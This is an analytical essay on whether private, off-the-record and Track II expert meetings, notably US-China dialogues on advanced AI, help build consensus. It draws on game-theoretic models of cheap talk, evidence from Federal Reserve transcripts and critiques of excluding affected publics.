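# Do off-the-record expert meetings help build consensus and governance for advanced AI?

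## What these meetings are and what would count as success

Off-the-record expert meetings are private gatherings where scientists, former officials and company staff discuss a policy problem on the understanding that nobody will publish or attribute what they say. Scientists and diplomats have used the format since the 1950s, at first mainly to discuss nuclear weapons. More recently, organisers have used it for advanced AI, meaning the most capable AI systems and the stronger ones that developers expect to build. Many of these newer meetings bring together people from the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies. Do people who talk in private come closer to agreeing about the risks, and does their agreement ever reach the governments and companies that could act on it?

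A meeting in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025 is a fairly typical example. Eight Americans and about twice as many Chinese delegates discussed semiconductors, AI, mobile networks and trade between their countries. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the American side, and Xu Lin, a former official of China's economic planning agency, led the Chinese side. The other delegates included professors, trade association officers, consultants and an insurance executive. Their joint text, NCUSCR's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026), lists the delegates by name. It recommends that neither country conduct cyber-attacks on the other's AI data centres, and that the two governments open talks on AI safety, with a focus on compatible ways of testing models. It also calls for leading laboratories and safety experts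 to hold a dialogue on "loss of control", the case in which people can no longer steer or stop an AI system. The text does not show who proposed the clause on data centres, who objected to it, or what the first draft looked like.

### What stays secret

At an off-the-record meeting, nobody may publish or attribute anything said, except for text the participants jointly agree to release. The Chatham House Rule is looser. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, adopted it in 1927, according to *Chatham House Rule*, a guide from the American research institute RFF. Chatham House's wording says participants "are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal who spoke, who else attended or which organisations any of these people belong to. A guest at a dinner under the Rule may therefore write that somebody there thought current safety tests worthless, as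 long as nothing in the sentence identifies the speaker, whereas a guest at an off-the-record dinner may not report the remark at all. The Forum for Cooperation on AI held its dialogue of 23 July 2026 under the Chatham House Rule, according to an editor's note to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

People arguing about "secret meetings" often conflate four things that an organiser can hide: who attended, who said what, what was said, and that the meeting took place.

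| Arrangement | Who attends | Who said what | What people said | That it took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House Rule | secret | secret | open | open |
| Off the record | the host decides | secret | secret, apart from any agreed text | usually open |
| Beijing, October 2025 | open | secret | secret, apart from the agreed text | open |
| Fully secret talks | secret | secret | secret | secret |

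The reasons for hiding each one differ. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such events, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommend keeping secret who said what so that participants can speak freely. They are unsure about hiding the guest list. An unpublished list lowers the political risk of attending, but it also denies participants credit for working on safety and can make the event less credible. They also concede that confidentiality can reduce accountability in harmful ways and may do more harm than good in meetings between governments.

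In more dangerous settings, some organisers keep even the existence of a meeting quiet, because people who talk to the enemy may be seen as traitors at home (Burgess and Burgess, 2010, *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*). By contrast, organisers invited journalists to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for work on recombinant DNA.

### Official and unofficial tracks

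Diplomats classify talks between rivals by who takes part. Track I is official diplomacy between governments. Track II is unofficial talk between private citizens of rival countries, often experts and former officials. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) defines Track 1.5 as talks in which serving officials join the experts but take part unofficially. For example, the Asia Society, an American non-profit, and a department of the Chinese Communist Party hosted a Track 1.5 dialogue for about 40 people in Beijing on 25 August 2026. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) lists Chinese government officials among those present, and mentions figures from "strategic and business circles" on the American side.

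The term "track two" first appeared in print in 1981, in a *Foreign Policy* article that the American diplomat Joseph Montville co-wrote. The article defined it as "unofficial, non-structured interaction", based on the assumption that appeals to good will and reasonableness can ease a conflict. In his 2006 retrospective, *Track Two Diplomacy*, Montville also quoted a fuller definition from 1987, which says that track two is "in no way a substitute" for official relations. It helps leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and without formal bargaining, and it educates public opinion so that leaders can more safely take risks for peace. Montville thought educating the public was the most neglected part of the idea. His concept is therefore broader than one that treats privacy as the essence of track two.

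The practice predates its name. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War took part in the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, as individuals and mostly off the record, according to Street, the secretary of British Pugwash. The best-known AI counterpart is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) counts 14 rounds since October 2019.

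Governments tolerate Track II, and sometimes encourage it, partly because no official speaks for them, so they can disown anything said. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings talks, spoke of "total deniability" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). But a meeting that is Track II for its American participants may be closer to Track 1.5 for its Chinese ones. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts, and think this may limit what they can say.

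### How a meeting runs

US-China meetings often have a host from each country. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR), a New York non-profit, ran the October 2025 meeting with the China-U.S. Green Fund, which Xu chairs. It was the eighth round in a series NCUSCR started in 2019.

The money comes from foundations, private donors and probably companies. NCUSCR's *General Atlantic*, a page about an investment firm, lists this dialogue, presumably because the firm supports it. CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation, backed a Beijing dialogue that covered AI and nuclear security. The sums can be modest. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reports in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that it has made or advised on grants of $100,000 each for US-China dialogues at Brookings and at Carnegie China, and €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risk. Guest and colleagues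 advise organisers to look for funders that neither country regards as partisan, since a side that suspects bias is less likely to engage with the recommendations.

The hosts then choose whom to invite. NCUSCR describes its participants as evenly divided between the two countries. That was true of the first round, with ten from each, but not of the 2025 round. Organisers want people with expertise, access to decision-makers and a willingness to engage. Guest and colleagues suggest inviting people who are keen to work with others on AI safety, and people with varied views of the rival country. Choosing people who already want to cooperate makes for a productive meeting, but their agreement is weaker evidence of whether their countries could agree.

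Some hosts consult officials in advance. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund describes a US-Iranian dialogue whose hosts consulted American officials before the meetings, with briefings in both countries afterwards. The participants met 14 times over six years, starting in December 2002.

Formal sessions can be stiff even after everyone has accepted the confidentiality rule. Organisers and participants told Founders Pledge that Chinese delegates often read out prepared statements and speak more candidly in side conversations. Several thought that evening drinks helped. A good facilitator notices when people are misunderstanding each other, and may split a deadlocked group into smaller ones. In Beijing, the Chinese word *anquan* was one source of confusion because it can mean both "safety" and "security". The delegates noted in their NCUSCR text that it does not correspond exactly to what Americans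 mean by "AI security".

These meetings also differ in whether participants write a joint text. The digital economy series ends each round with a consensus agreement. Both delegations must be able to defend every line of it at home, which tends to make the wording cautious. The Beijing delegates, for instance, set aside uniform standards and settled on making the two countries' test methods compatible as a realistic near-term aim. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, sees an advantage in not writing a joint text. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sacks said that people at such talks speak more candidly and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public.

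Hosts who want a public record without negotiating a text can issue a readout, a short summary released after a private meeting, or write a longer report under their own names. Thornton and Sparkman (2026) wrote such a report, *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization*, on a Track II meeting held in May 2026, attributing views to "participants" or "both sides". Guest and colleagues think readouts could be particularly useful in AI. If each country holds back on safety measures because it believes the other would not reciprocate, public evidence that experts in both are worried may help ease the deadlock.

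The last step is to brief officials privately. NCUSCR and the Green Fund send each consensus agreement to the relevant agencies in both governments. Participants also report back less formally. Organisers told Founders Pledge that each side expects the other's participants to brief their own government, even when no official attends. One official who took part in US-China talks on AI and biological risk was sure that every meeting included somebody whose job was to collect information, and did not mind, since the point was to get information across. Guest and colleagues think it neither possible nor desirable to hide the guest list from governments. In practice, confidentiality mainly keeps information from the press, the public and experts who were not invited, while the governments concerned can usually find out a good deal.

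### What success would look like

Organisers tend to describe success in terms such as "trust" and "common ground", which are hard to check. An ordered list of five results is more useful because each result requires its own kind of evidence.

1. **Participants change their minds.** The evidence is a difference between what they said or wrote before and after.
2. **They agree a text.** This is easy to verify if they publish it.
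3. **Officials take it up.** Memos, officials' recollections or wording that reappears in government papers can show this.
4. **A rule or agreement follows.** It may be a treaty, a law, a joint statement by leaders or a company policy.
5. **It lasts.** The result has become a durable norm, a rule of conduct that most of those concerned still follow years later, whether or not it is law.

The Beijing delegates reached the second rung, and the hosts were trying for the third when they sent the delegates' text to government agencies. A meeting can also skip a rung. *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton, 2012), which catalogued 79 unofficial Israeli-Palestinian projects, distinguishes meetings designed to produce proposals that diplomats can adopt from meetings designed to build relationships and trust. The second kind may never produce a document and still shape the views of somebody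 who later negotiates for a government. It would be unfair to count the missing document against such a meeting, but its organisers should then offer other evidence that it had some effect. Success is hard to assess because results on the lower rungs are mostly out of public sight, while those on the upper rungs are visible but have many possible causes.

Moving from the second rung to the third depends on transfer, in which ideas or changed views from an unofficial meeting reach official negotiation or policy. USIP lists confidential briefings, memos, speeches and newspaper articles among the usual channels. According to an article in Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public servants, transfer is "harder than it seems" because officials are instinctively wary.

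Transfer has worked in at least one case outside AI. China and the United States stopped talking directly about military matters after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, at the time the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that American officials used Track II dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. She said they then took those ideas back into formal channels and negotiated. At their 2023 summit in California, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military dialogue.

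How much credit the unofficial meetings deserve depends on their counterfactual influence, the difference they made compared with what would have happened without them. On Beran's account, the ideas came from officials and formal channels were available for the bargaining, so the military talks might well have resumed anyway, perhaps later or after a clumsier first offer. The meetings probably gave Washington an easy way to test its proposals, which is useful but much less significant than causing the agreement. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who took part in Track II talks on military AI, went much further, telling NPR that the two leaders' 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons "was only possible" because of years of quiet dialogue. Supporting that claim would require evidence that officials lacked the idea, or could not have agreed on it,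 before the unofficial talks took it up.

Supporters of these meetings argue that privacy helps because rivals can admit doubts and try out offers that they could not risk in public. Critics argue that privacy does too much harm because it shuts out people who will live with the results and hides who shaped those results. Sceptics argue that unofficial talks, private or public, have little effect unless governments are ready to act on them.

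## The case for privacy: frank speech, deniability and changed minds

Much of the case for private meetings is that they protect participants from consequences at home. A company scientist who tells Chinese colleagues that her employer's safety tests miss a lot has given them something useful. If a newspaper reports the remark, she may lose her job, and a senator may ask why she is describing an American company's weaknesses to a rival. A Chinese professor who voices doubts about Beijing's AI plans runs other risks. Sacks, who joined several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that they were "very substantive". She said she hears "a sense of shared vulnerability and shared precarity created by AI" at such meetings, which is awkward to express in public while the two governments are fighting over chips.

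### The price of a frank remark

The argument has a simple form. Suppose an expert gains *b* from speaking frankly, perhaps because a frank answer comes back, and loses *c* if somebody traces the remark home. If the chance of that is *p*, the expected loss is *p* × *c*, and the expert speaks when

*b* > *p* × *c*, which is the same as *p* < *b* / *c*.

If *b* = 3 and *c* = 10 (numbers invented for illustration), the expert speaks up as long as *p*, the chance of exposure, is below 0.3. On a public stage *p* is 1, so the expected loss is 10 and the expert says something bland. In a room where *p* is 0.1, the expected loss is 1, so the same expert, with the same opinions, speaks up.

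This is also a reason to keep meetings small. If each listener independently has a 2% chance of leaking a remark, 17 listeners bring *p* to about 0.29, and an eighteenth takes it just past 0.30. On these made-up figures, the Beijing meeting of October 2025, with about 24 people in the room, was too big for real candour. In practice, leaks are not independent, and people who want another invitation have a reason to keep quiet.

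Confidentiality hides much less from governments than from the press, so it probably protects an American expert worried about headlines better than a Chinese academic worried about a ministry. That may partly explain why Chinese delegates so often read out prepared statements.

### Ideas that a government can disown

Governments face a similar problem. An official who proposes a mutual ban on attacking AI data centres reveals something about what the government would accept, and the other side can treat that as already conceded and ask for more. If a retired official makes the same proposal at a think-tank meeting, the government can still say it never offered anything.

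Edelman made this case on a Brookings podcast in July 2026. He described Track II as a place to explore "not policies, but ideas of ways in which there can be overlap". He compared it with a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity that he took part in for years. Those experts tried to reach common understandings, and governments could then adopt some of them or walk away.

Deniability also has a drawback, because the other side cannot rely on an offer that a government can disown. When American officials used Track II to float ideas for resuming military talks with China, the ideas were useful only if the Chinese participants suspected that somebody in Washington was behind them. If the participants had been certain, the officials could hardly have denied involvement. Deniability therefore works best when the listener strongly suspects official backing but has no proof.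 This requires people with known connections to government and counterparts who are used to interpreting what they say.

Edelman also said that people in government do not have time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies of every element", and hope that outside experts will do that work and come up with more creative options. This seems right, and it is a reason for experts to meet, but not for them to meet in private, since a university could publish the 50-page study.

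Officials also do not always use the preparation that unofficial dialogues offer. Ryan Hass, a former White House official on China who hosted Edelman on the podcast, described the Biden administration's single official AI dialogue with China as "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue was already running when Biden took office, but whatever its participants had learned about each other's priorities by then did not keep the official meeting from going badly.

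### Repeated contact and changed minds

The argument so far is that privacy helps people voice opinions they already hold. An older tradition in conflict resolution also tries to change those opinions. In the 1960s and 1970s John Burton, the Harvard scholar Herbert Kelman and others developed the problem-solving workshop, in which an unofficial third party brings together influential people from communities in conflict. According to Çuhadar and Dayton, participants usually arrive thinking that whatever one side gains the other must lose, and the organisers want them to come to see the conflict as a "mutually shared problem" and look for a solution together. To do this, people have to talk about fear, humiliation and the ways each side dehumanises the other, and few would do so with their own press in the room. From the 1980s Kelman ran such meetings between people close to Israeli decision-makers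 and people close to the Palestine Liberation Organization.

The US-China AI talks also rely on off-the-record, repeated meetings, but their organisers claim less for them. Edelman said the Brookings dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", and he did not suggest that it had reduced the distrust between the two governments. Repeated meetings can still help even if the two sides grow no warmer. People who expect to face the same counterparts again have a reason not to mislead them, and after several rounds each delegation knows whose predictions about the other government were accurate. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told NPR that the talks give policy circles "a sort of road map" of each side's views and likely reactions.

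Hass added that progress over seven years had been uneven, with sudden jumps after some meetings where nothing seemed to happen. That fits most people's experience of difficult conversations. It also makes the claim hard to test, because an organiser can always say that a fruitless meeting laid the groundwork for later progress.

Evidence that anyone changed their mind is thin. Shanahan told NPR that he had noticed a shift among Chinese participants, who now admit to being behind in some areas of AI but think the subject too important not to discuss. He said the shift came as the technology advanced and the risks became clearer, so Chinese experts who had never attended a Track II meeting may have moved just as far. Admirers of the Pugwash conferences make a similar claim about Soviet scientists, which has the same weakness.

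### When private words are believable

An expert who feels safe enough to speak may still not tell the truth, because privacy makes both convenient lies and awkward admissions less risky. The best-known work on whether listeners should believe what they hear comes from economics.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, study a speaker who knows something that two listeners do not. "Cheap talk" means claims that a speaker loses nothing by making, that nobody can check and that bind nobody. In their model, each listener chooses an action based on which of two possible states she believes the world is in, and the speaker cares about both listeners' actions. For each listener in each state, the model uses one number for how much the speaker gains when that listener believes the truth instead of the falsehood. A negative number means the speaker is tempted to lie to that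 listener.

In private, a listener can believe the speaker only if her number is not negative in either state. If he is tempted to lie in even one state, she can trust neither message, because she can't tell an honest "A" from a dishonest one. In public, both listeners hear the same claim, so the speaker adds their two numbers in each state, and the claim is believable only if neither sum is negative.

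Suppose a scientist at an AI company knows whether the company would slow down if its rivals did. The listeners are a group of foreign scientists and the company's investors. The numbers below are again invented. In each pair, the first number is the gain if the company would slow down and the second is the gain if it would not.

| Case | Foreign scientists | Investors | Sum in public | Where an honest claim is believable |
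|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subversion | 2, 2 | −5, 3 | −3, 5 | In private with the foreign scientists |
| One-sided discipline | 2, 2 | −1, 1 | 1, 3 | In private with the foreign scientists, and in public |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | Only in public |

Subversion is the case that defenders of off-the-record meetings have in mind. The scientist would be honest with foreign colleagues in private, but a company that would slow down has a strong reason to hide this from investors, so its public statements are worthless. Farrell and Gibbons give treaty negotiations as an example. They suggest that if every statement were public, the real content might disappear, "leaving only vacuous posturing". In one-sided discipline, the temptation to mislead investors is milder, and the scientist's wish to be honest with colleagues outweighs it. Investors then learn something from a public statement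 that they could not have learned from a private one.

Mutual discipline is the case that counts against private diplomacy. Here the scientist wants foreign colleagues to think the company would slow down, whatever the truth, and wants investors to think it would not. Neither group should believe what it hears in private. When the scientist speaks to both at once, these incentives roughly cancel out, so the public claim has some credibility. There are two further cases, one in which honest talk works both in private and in public, and one in which it works in neither setting.

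In the model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately would also be honest with both together, because if honesty leaves him no worse off with either listener, it leaves him no worse off with both. Publicity therefore prevents honest talk only when the speaker was already tempted to mislead one of the audiences. In the subversion case, he tells the foreign scientists the truth in private while the investors are left guessing, which illustrates the complaint of critics who worry about who is missing from these meetings.

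A speaker can also choose a forum strategically. Farrell and Gibbons show that a speaker sometimes does best when nobody learns anything, for example when both audiences will act as he wants if they remain uncertain. Such a speaker may refuse to say anything in public but talk freely in private without revealing anything. A company that will talk about slowing down only behind closed doors could be in the subversion case or could be one of these speakers, and an outsider cannot tell which from its preference for privacy alone.

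*Lobbying with two audiences*, a later paper, adapts the model to speakers who can prove what they say, for instance by handing over test results. It reports that mutual discipline then disappears, and that the speaker may instead reveal everything to each audience in private but not everything in public. A listener who knows that proof exists draws conclusions from silence. Alone with one audience, the speaker usually wants to prove at least one of the two states, so if he stays quiet, the listener can infer the other. With both audiences present, proving either state may lose him more with one than it gains him with the other, so he can stay quiet in both states. In this case the speaker is always better off in public, so the people who would learn most from a private session have to insist on one.

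Technical judgements, such as how often a safety test misses a dangerous ability, look well suited to private talk between experts at AI meetings. Both sides would like to avoid accidents, which gives the speaker a reason to be honest with foreign colleagues, while investors and politicians at home may react badly. Private talk is less useful for statements of intention, such as "we would stop if you did". Almost any company or government would like its rivals to believe that, so saying it privately to a rival proves little. The model leaves out reputation, as Farrell and Gibbons note, and participants have more reason to be honest in the fourteenth round of a dialogue than at a single evening meeting. Even so, someone who means a promise of restraint should usually be willing to make it where the domestic audience can hear.

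### What happened when the Federal Reserve's members lost their privacy

It is hard to check whether people speak more freely in private, because there is usually no record of what they say there. One exception is the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Its 19 members are seven governors in Washington and 12 presidents of regional banks, and 12 of the 19 vote at any one time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but only after typing nearly verbatim transcripts, which they filed.

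Most members of the Fed's rate-setting committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay and later extended the policy to new ones. Alan Greenspan, then the chairman, had warned Congress against early publication. He said members tested ideas on each other and often changed their views, which they could not do if their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" were soon to be public. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could now test his warning by comparing what the same people said before and after they knew that outsiders would read their words.

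Ellen Meade, a longtime Fed staff economist, and David Stasavage were the first to use the episode this way. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), they examined whether publishing deliberations makes members with careers to protect less willing to disagree aloud. Votes are a poor guide to disagreement because the committee under Greenspan nearly always voted close to unanimously. Meade therefore read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded, in 1,205 instances, whether a member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or argued for a lower or higher rate. Members disagreed far more in discussion than in their votes, but they became less likely to voice disagreement after 1993.

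Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the full text. They focused on the 19 members serving at the time of the revelation and compared the four years before it with the four years after. They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members present their view of the economy, mostly from prepared material. In the second, their remarks are less scripted because they are responding to the chairman's interest rate proposal. The changes below are averages per member, relative to the level before November 1993.

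| What they measured | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% (weak evidence) | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | no clear change | −15.7% |
| Questions | no clear change | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

In the discussion of interest rates, members spoke at greater length but less often, making about 5.3 statements per meeting, down from 6.3. They asked far fewer questions and quoted many more figures. It looks as if they were reading to each other. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair who was on the staff in 1993, remembers a similar change. In Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026), Kohn said members relied more on prepared statements and prepared more thoroughly as a result. He said, "Did it impede discussion? Yes, to some extent."

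Hansen and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these averages. The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, and deleting a remark such as "yes, I see" lowers the count of statements. The economy and the way economists talked about monetary policy also changed. To address this, the second half of the study compares members with each other at the same meetings. Newer members had more to prove to the outside world, so publicity should have affected them more. The estimates compare a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system.

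In the discussion of interest rates, newcomers cut their statements by a further 34% of the earlier average and their questions by 52%. The estimated probability that they would go along with Greenspan rather than dissent rose slightly, by 3.5%. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if privacy had been lost in 1990, they found almost no effect, which suggests that the loss of privacy did cause the pattern.

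The evidence on disagreement is weaker than the evidence on questions and scripts. Hansen and colleagues found no clear change in the estimated probability of dissent across the committee as a whole. When they compared newcomers with veterans using Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, the result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. They cite a laboratory experiment by Fehrler and Hughes that also found people conforming more under transparency.

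Openness also had benefits. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers cited 48% more numbers than before, relative to veterans, and raised a wider range of topics, which suggests they were preparing more. Hansen and colleagues also measured influence by checking whether the topics one member raised turned up later in what others said. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next grew by between 1.6% and 12.4%, depending on how topics are compared. The researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity.

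This conclusion relies heavily on the measure. Members can take up a newcomer's topic because it is important, or because a well-prepared paragraph full of figures is easy to respond to. Nobody has shown whether the committee set better interest rates before or after 1993. Still, the finding that people came better prepared when they expected an audience complicates any claim that the Fed proves privacy improves deliberation.

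Some of the lost argument may have moved elsewhere. Calomiris (2020) believes that members settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. From 1957 to 2013 the governors cast 208 dissenting votes and the regional presidents 241, but only four of the 76 dissents between 1994 and 2013 came from governors. The governors work in the same buildings as the chairman, who used to call on them individually before meetings. Such private conversations would not explain the main results, though, which become stronger when Hansen and colleagues leave the governors out. Argument could still move elsewhere in AI diplomacy. If organisers held a US-China dialogue in public, the participants would probably agree by phone beforehand what to say, and fewer people would take part in the real conversation than in an ordinary Track II meeting.

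Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chairman in 2026, would like to restore some of the old privacy. Officials who know they are being recorded "instinctively tend to hedge their bets", he said in an interview that Reuters quoted. After a 2014 review by Warsh, the Bank of England stopped recording the first round of its policy meetings, but it publishes transcripts of the final round, where members explain their votes. Outsiders cannot watch members change their minds, but they can read the reasons each named member gave and challenge them. That makes the privacy much easier to justify than if the reasons were secret too.

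A Track II meeting comes fairly close to this if it publishes a signed text with an explanation, but not if it ends without any text. The arrangement will not satisfy everyone. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed and politics, told Reuters that once people learn the recorder is off, "suspicions grow".

### How far a central bank resembles a meeting of rivals

Both settings bring together a couple of dozen specialists who meet repeatedly, know each other's views and worry about how they look to outsiders. But Fed officials work for the same institution and have the same legal goals. Much of what looks like a clash of values among them reflects different beliefs about how many jobs would be lost in reducing inflation, according to the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025). American and Chinese experts also disagree about facts, but they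 come from countries that each want to win.

The Fed committee also had a dominant chair, so conforming meant agreeing with Greenspan. At a meeting of rivals, the safe course is to repeat your own country's position. If publicity makes people cautious in both settings, it should reduce open disagreement at the Fed but open agreement between Americans and Chinese. Transcripts of a public US-China meeting might therefore show frequent disagreement even if the participants were rarely candid.

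The penalty, *c*, may also be larger and more immediate in US-China talks, where a participant could look disloyal next week, than at the Fed, where an official risks looking foolish in five years. That is a reason to expect privacy to matter more among rivals than it did at the Fed. But the Fed's meetings were closed to the public both before and after 1993, and the change was in whether a record would eventually come out. The studies therefore don't directly test the difference between a closed meeting and an open one.

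The Fed could supply more evidence soon. In June 2026 Warsh appointed task forces on five subjects, including the Fed's communications, and hoped that most would finish by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026). Warsh has not said whether the transcripts will change, but if the Fed stops recording, researchers will lose the transcripts that made the earlier studies possible. The 1993 episode was informative because members thought they were speaking in private while a typist wrote everything down, and nobody could ethically arrange that at a diplomatic meeting.

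A direct test among AI experts would not be very difficult. Organisers of a long-running series could toss a coin before each working session to decide whether to hold it off the record or publish a summary with names afterwards. An observer acceptable to both delegations would count questions, admissions of weakness and departures from prepared statements. Every participant would give sealed answers before the meeting to a few questions, such as how likely current tests are to catch a dangerous model, and would answer them again six months later. Experts whom the organisers had considered but not invited would do the same, to separate the effect of the meeting from the effect of the news. With 20 or 30 people per round, several series would need to pool their results to learn much. If participants were no franker in the off-the-record sessions, organisers would need another reason to keep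 meetings private.

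## The case against privacy: exclusion, hidden influence and lost scrutiny

Many critics would object to private meetings on AI even if a trial showed that experts speak more frankly in private. The frankness mainly benefits the participants, while everyone else is subject to any policy that follows. The critics come mostly from science and technology studies, which examines how experts gain authority over public questions, and from groups that campaign for workers, human rights and digital rights. They make at least five separate complaints, and a remedy for one may not address another.

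### Who is missing and who sets the question

The simplest complaint is that the people affected have no say. On 30 October 2023, two days before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO were among those who signed. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" and civil society's part in it "selective and limited". In their press release, the campaigners said big technology companies dominated the event (Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised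 by UK summit* reported that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had said only 100 people could attend because the venue was small, but the size of the venue doesn't explain how the guests were chosen.

The signatories wanted fairness, and they also thought the summit would miss useful knowledge. Their letter mentions people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm or are unfairly profiled by lenders because of their postcode. Someone who has tried to appeal against an automated dismissal knows things about AI that a laboratory scientist probably doesn't.

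Bletchley was an official summit whose host answered to Parliament. Nobody has to answer to Parliament or Congress for a Track II meeting, but such meetings don't make decisions. The complaint therefore matters more when a meeting is closer to a decision. It is fairly serious for the Beijing dialogue of October 2025, because the hosts send each agreed text directly to government agencies.

Countries can be excluded too. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that countries with fewer resources feel they are "receivers, not givers of the rules of AI". Guest and colleagues suggest inviting people from third countries even when the main aim is to bring Americans and Chinese together, partly because forums of a few great powers can lack legitimacy. But they also warn that a larger group finds it harder to agree, and that the Chinese side might feel outnumbered because many of the countries with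 leading AI experts are American allies.

A second complaint is that whoever attends defines the problem. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha made this argument about gene editing in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They say scientists narrow a question to the risks they know best and then dismiss wider objections as a failure to understand the science, when public opposition usually reflects different ideas about how to live with a technology. Their main example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, which kept ethics and biosecurity off its agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy said the scientists there "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

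Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, also argues that Asilomar encouraged an approach that "centers the knowledge of technical experts instead of publics", according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy*. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the meeting's legacy more in its model of scientists governing themselves than in any particular rule.

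The organisers' guide by Guest and colleagues recommends something close to what these critics fear. It favours meetings about catastrophic risks from AI systems that do not do what their developers intend, attended mainly by people with technical backgrounds, with facilitators who keep them on the subject. A narrow focus is sensible for a short meeting, since people who try to cover every harm from AI will cover each one superficially. But it could mislead an official who later asks what experts think should be done about AI and is given conclusions from a meeting that considered a much narrower question.

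The Bletchley letter made a version of this complaint when it described the "existential risks" of advanced systems as remote and speculative. That description is now harder to defend. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), draw on an international scientific review that found partial, possibly growing evidence for loss of control, AI-enabled hacking and large-scale effects on jobs. The review also found that scams, bias and privacy violations already cause harm. Both sets of risks are legitimate topics, which makes it more important who decides how much time each gets.

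### Influence, checking and consensus

Critics also worry that companies and funders gain influence that outsiders cannot see. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, examine a 2017 invitation-only conference at Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, organised the conference, which produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan argue that the process promoted the organisers' belief in protecting people in the distant future, restricted public engagement and strengthened industry's control over AI governance.

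Some of their evidence is weak. They write that much of the programme covered topics such as how to circumvent regulation, but the session description they quote is about how to "update legal systems, international treaties and algorithms". Their argument about conflicts of interest is stronger. They describe a meeting in 2000 where many organisers of the original Asilomar conference reviewed it with lawyers, ethicists and historians. The group concluded that the old model no longer suited genetics, partly because powerful commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Employees of AI companies have at least as much money at stake as those scientists did.

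Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, finds an older parallel in the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name. Wilson describes Cold War experts who advised the government and publicly campaigned for arms control while privately working for weapons-makers. Their arguments may still have been right, but listeners who knew about that work could have asked harder questions.

A Track II host can steer a discussion without telling anyone what to say, because the host picks the guests and usually decides who writes the first draft. Hosts also face little professional control, and in effect anyone with contacts and money could try hosting. Galipeau (2022), in *On the Ethics of Inclusion of Human Rights Abusers in Track Two*, notes that unofficial mediators need no certification, and summarises a 1995 critique by the scholar Nadim Rouhana, who was frustrated by the field's inconsistent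 practices.

Participants can also misuse a meeting. Galipeau describes parties to conflicts who attend talks only to look constructive, or who choose whichever forum suits their agenda. In Burundi in the 1990s, parties played rival mediators off against each other to gain legitimacy. An AI company could tell lawmakers that its staff attend international safety dialogues, and no outsider could find out whether the staff contributed anything.

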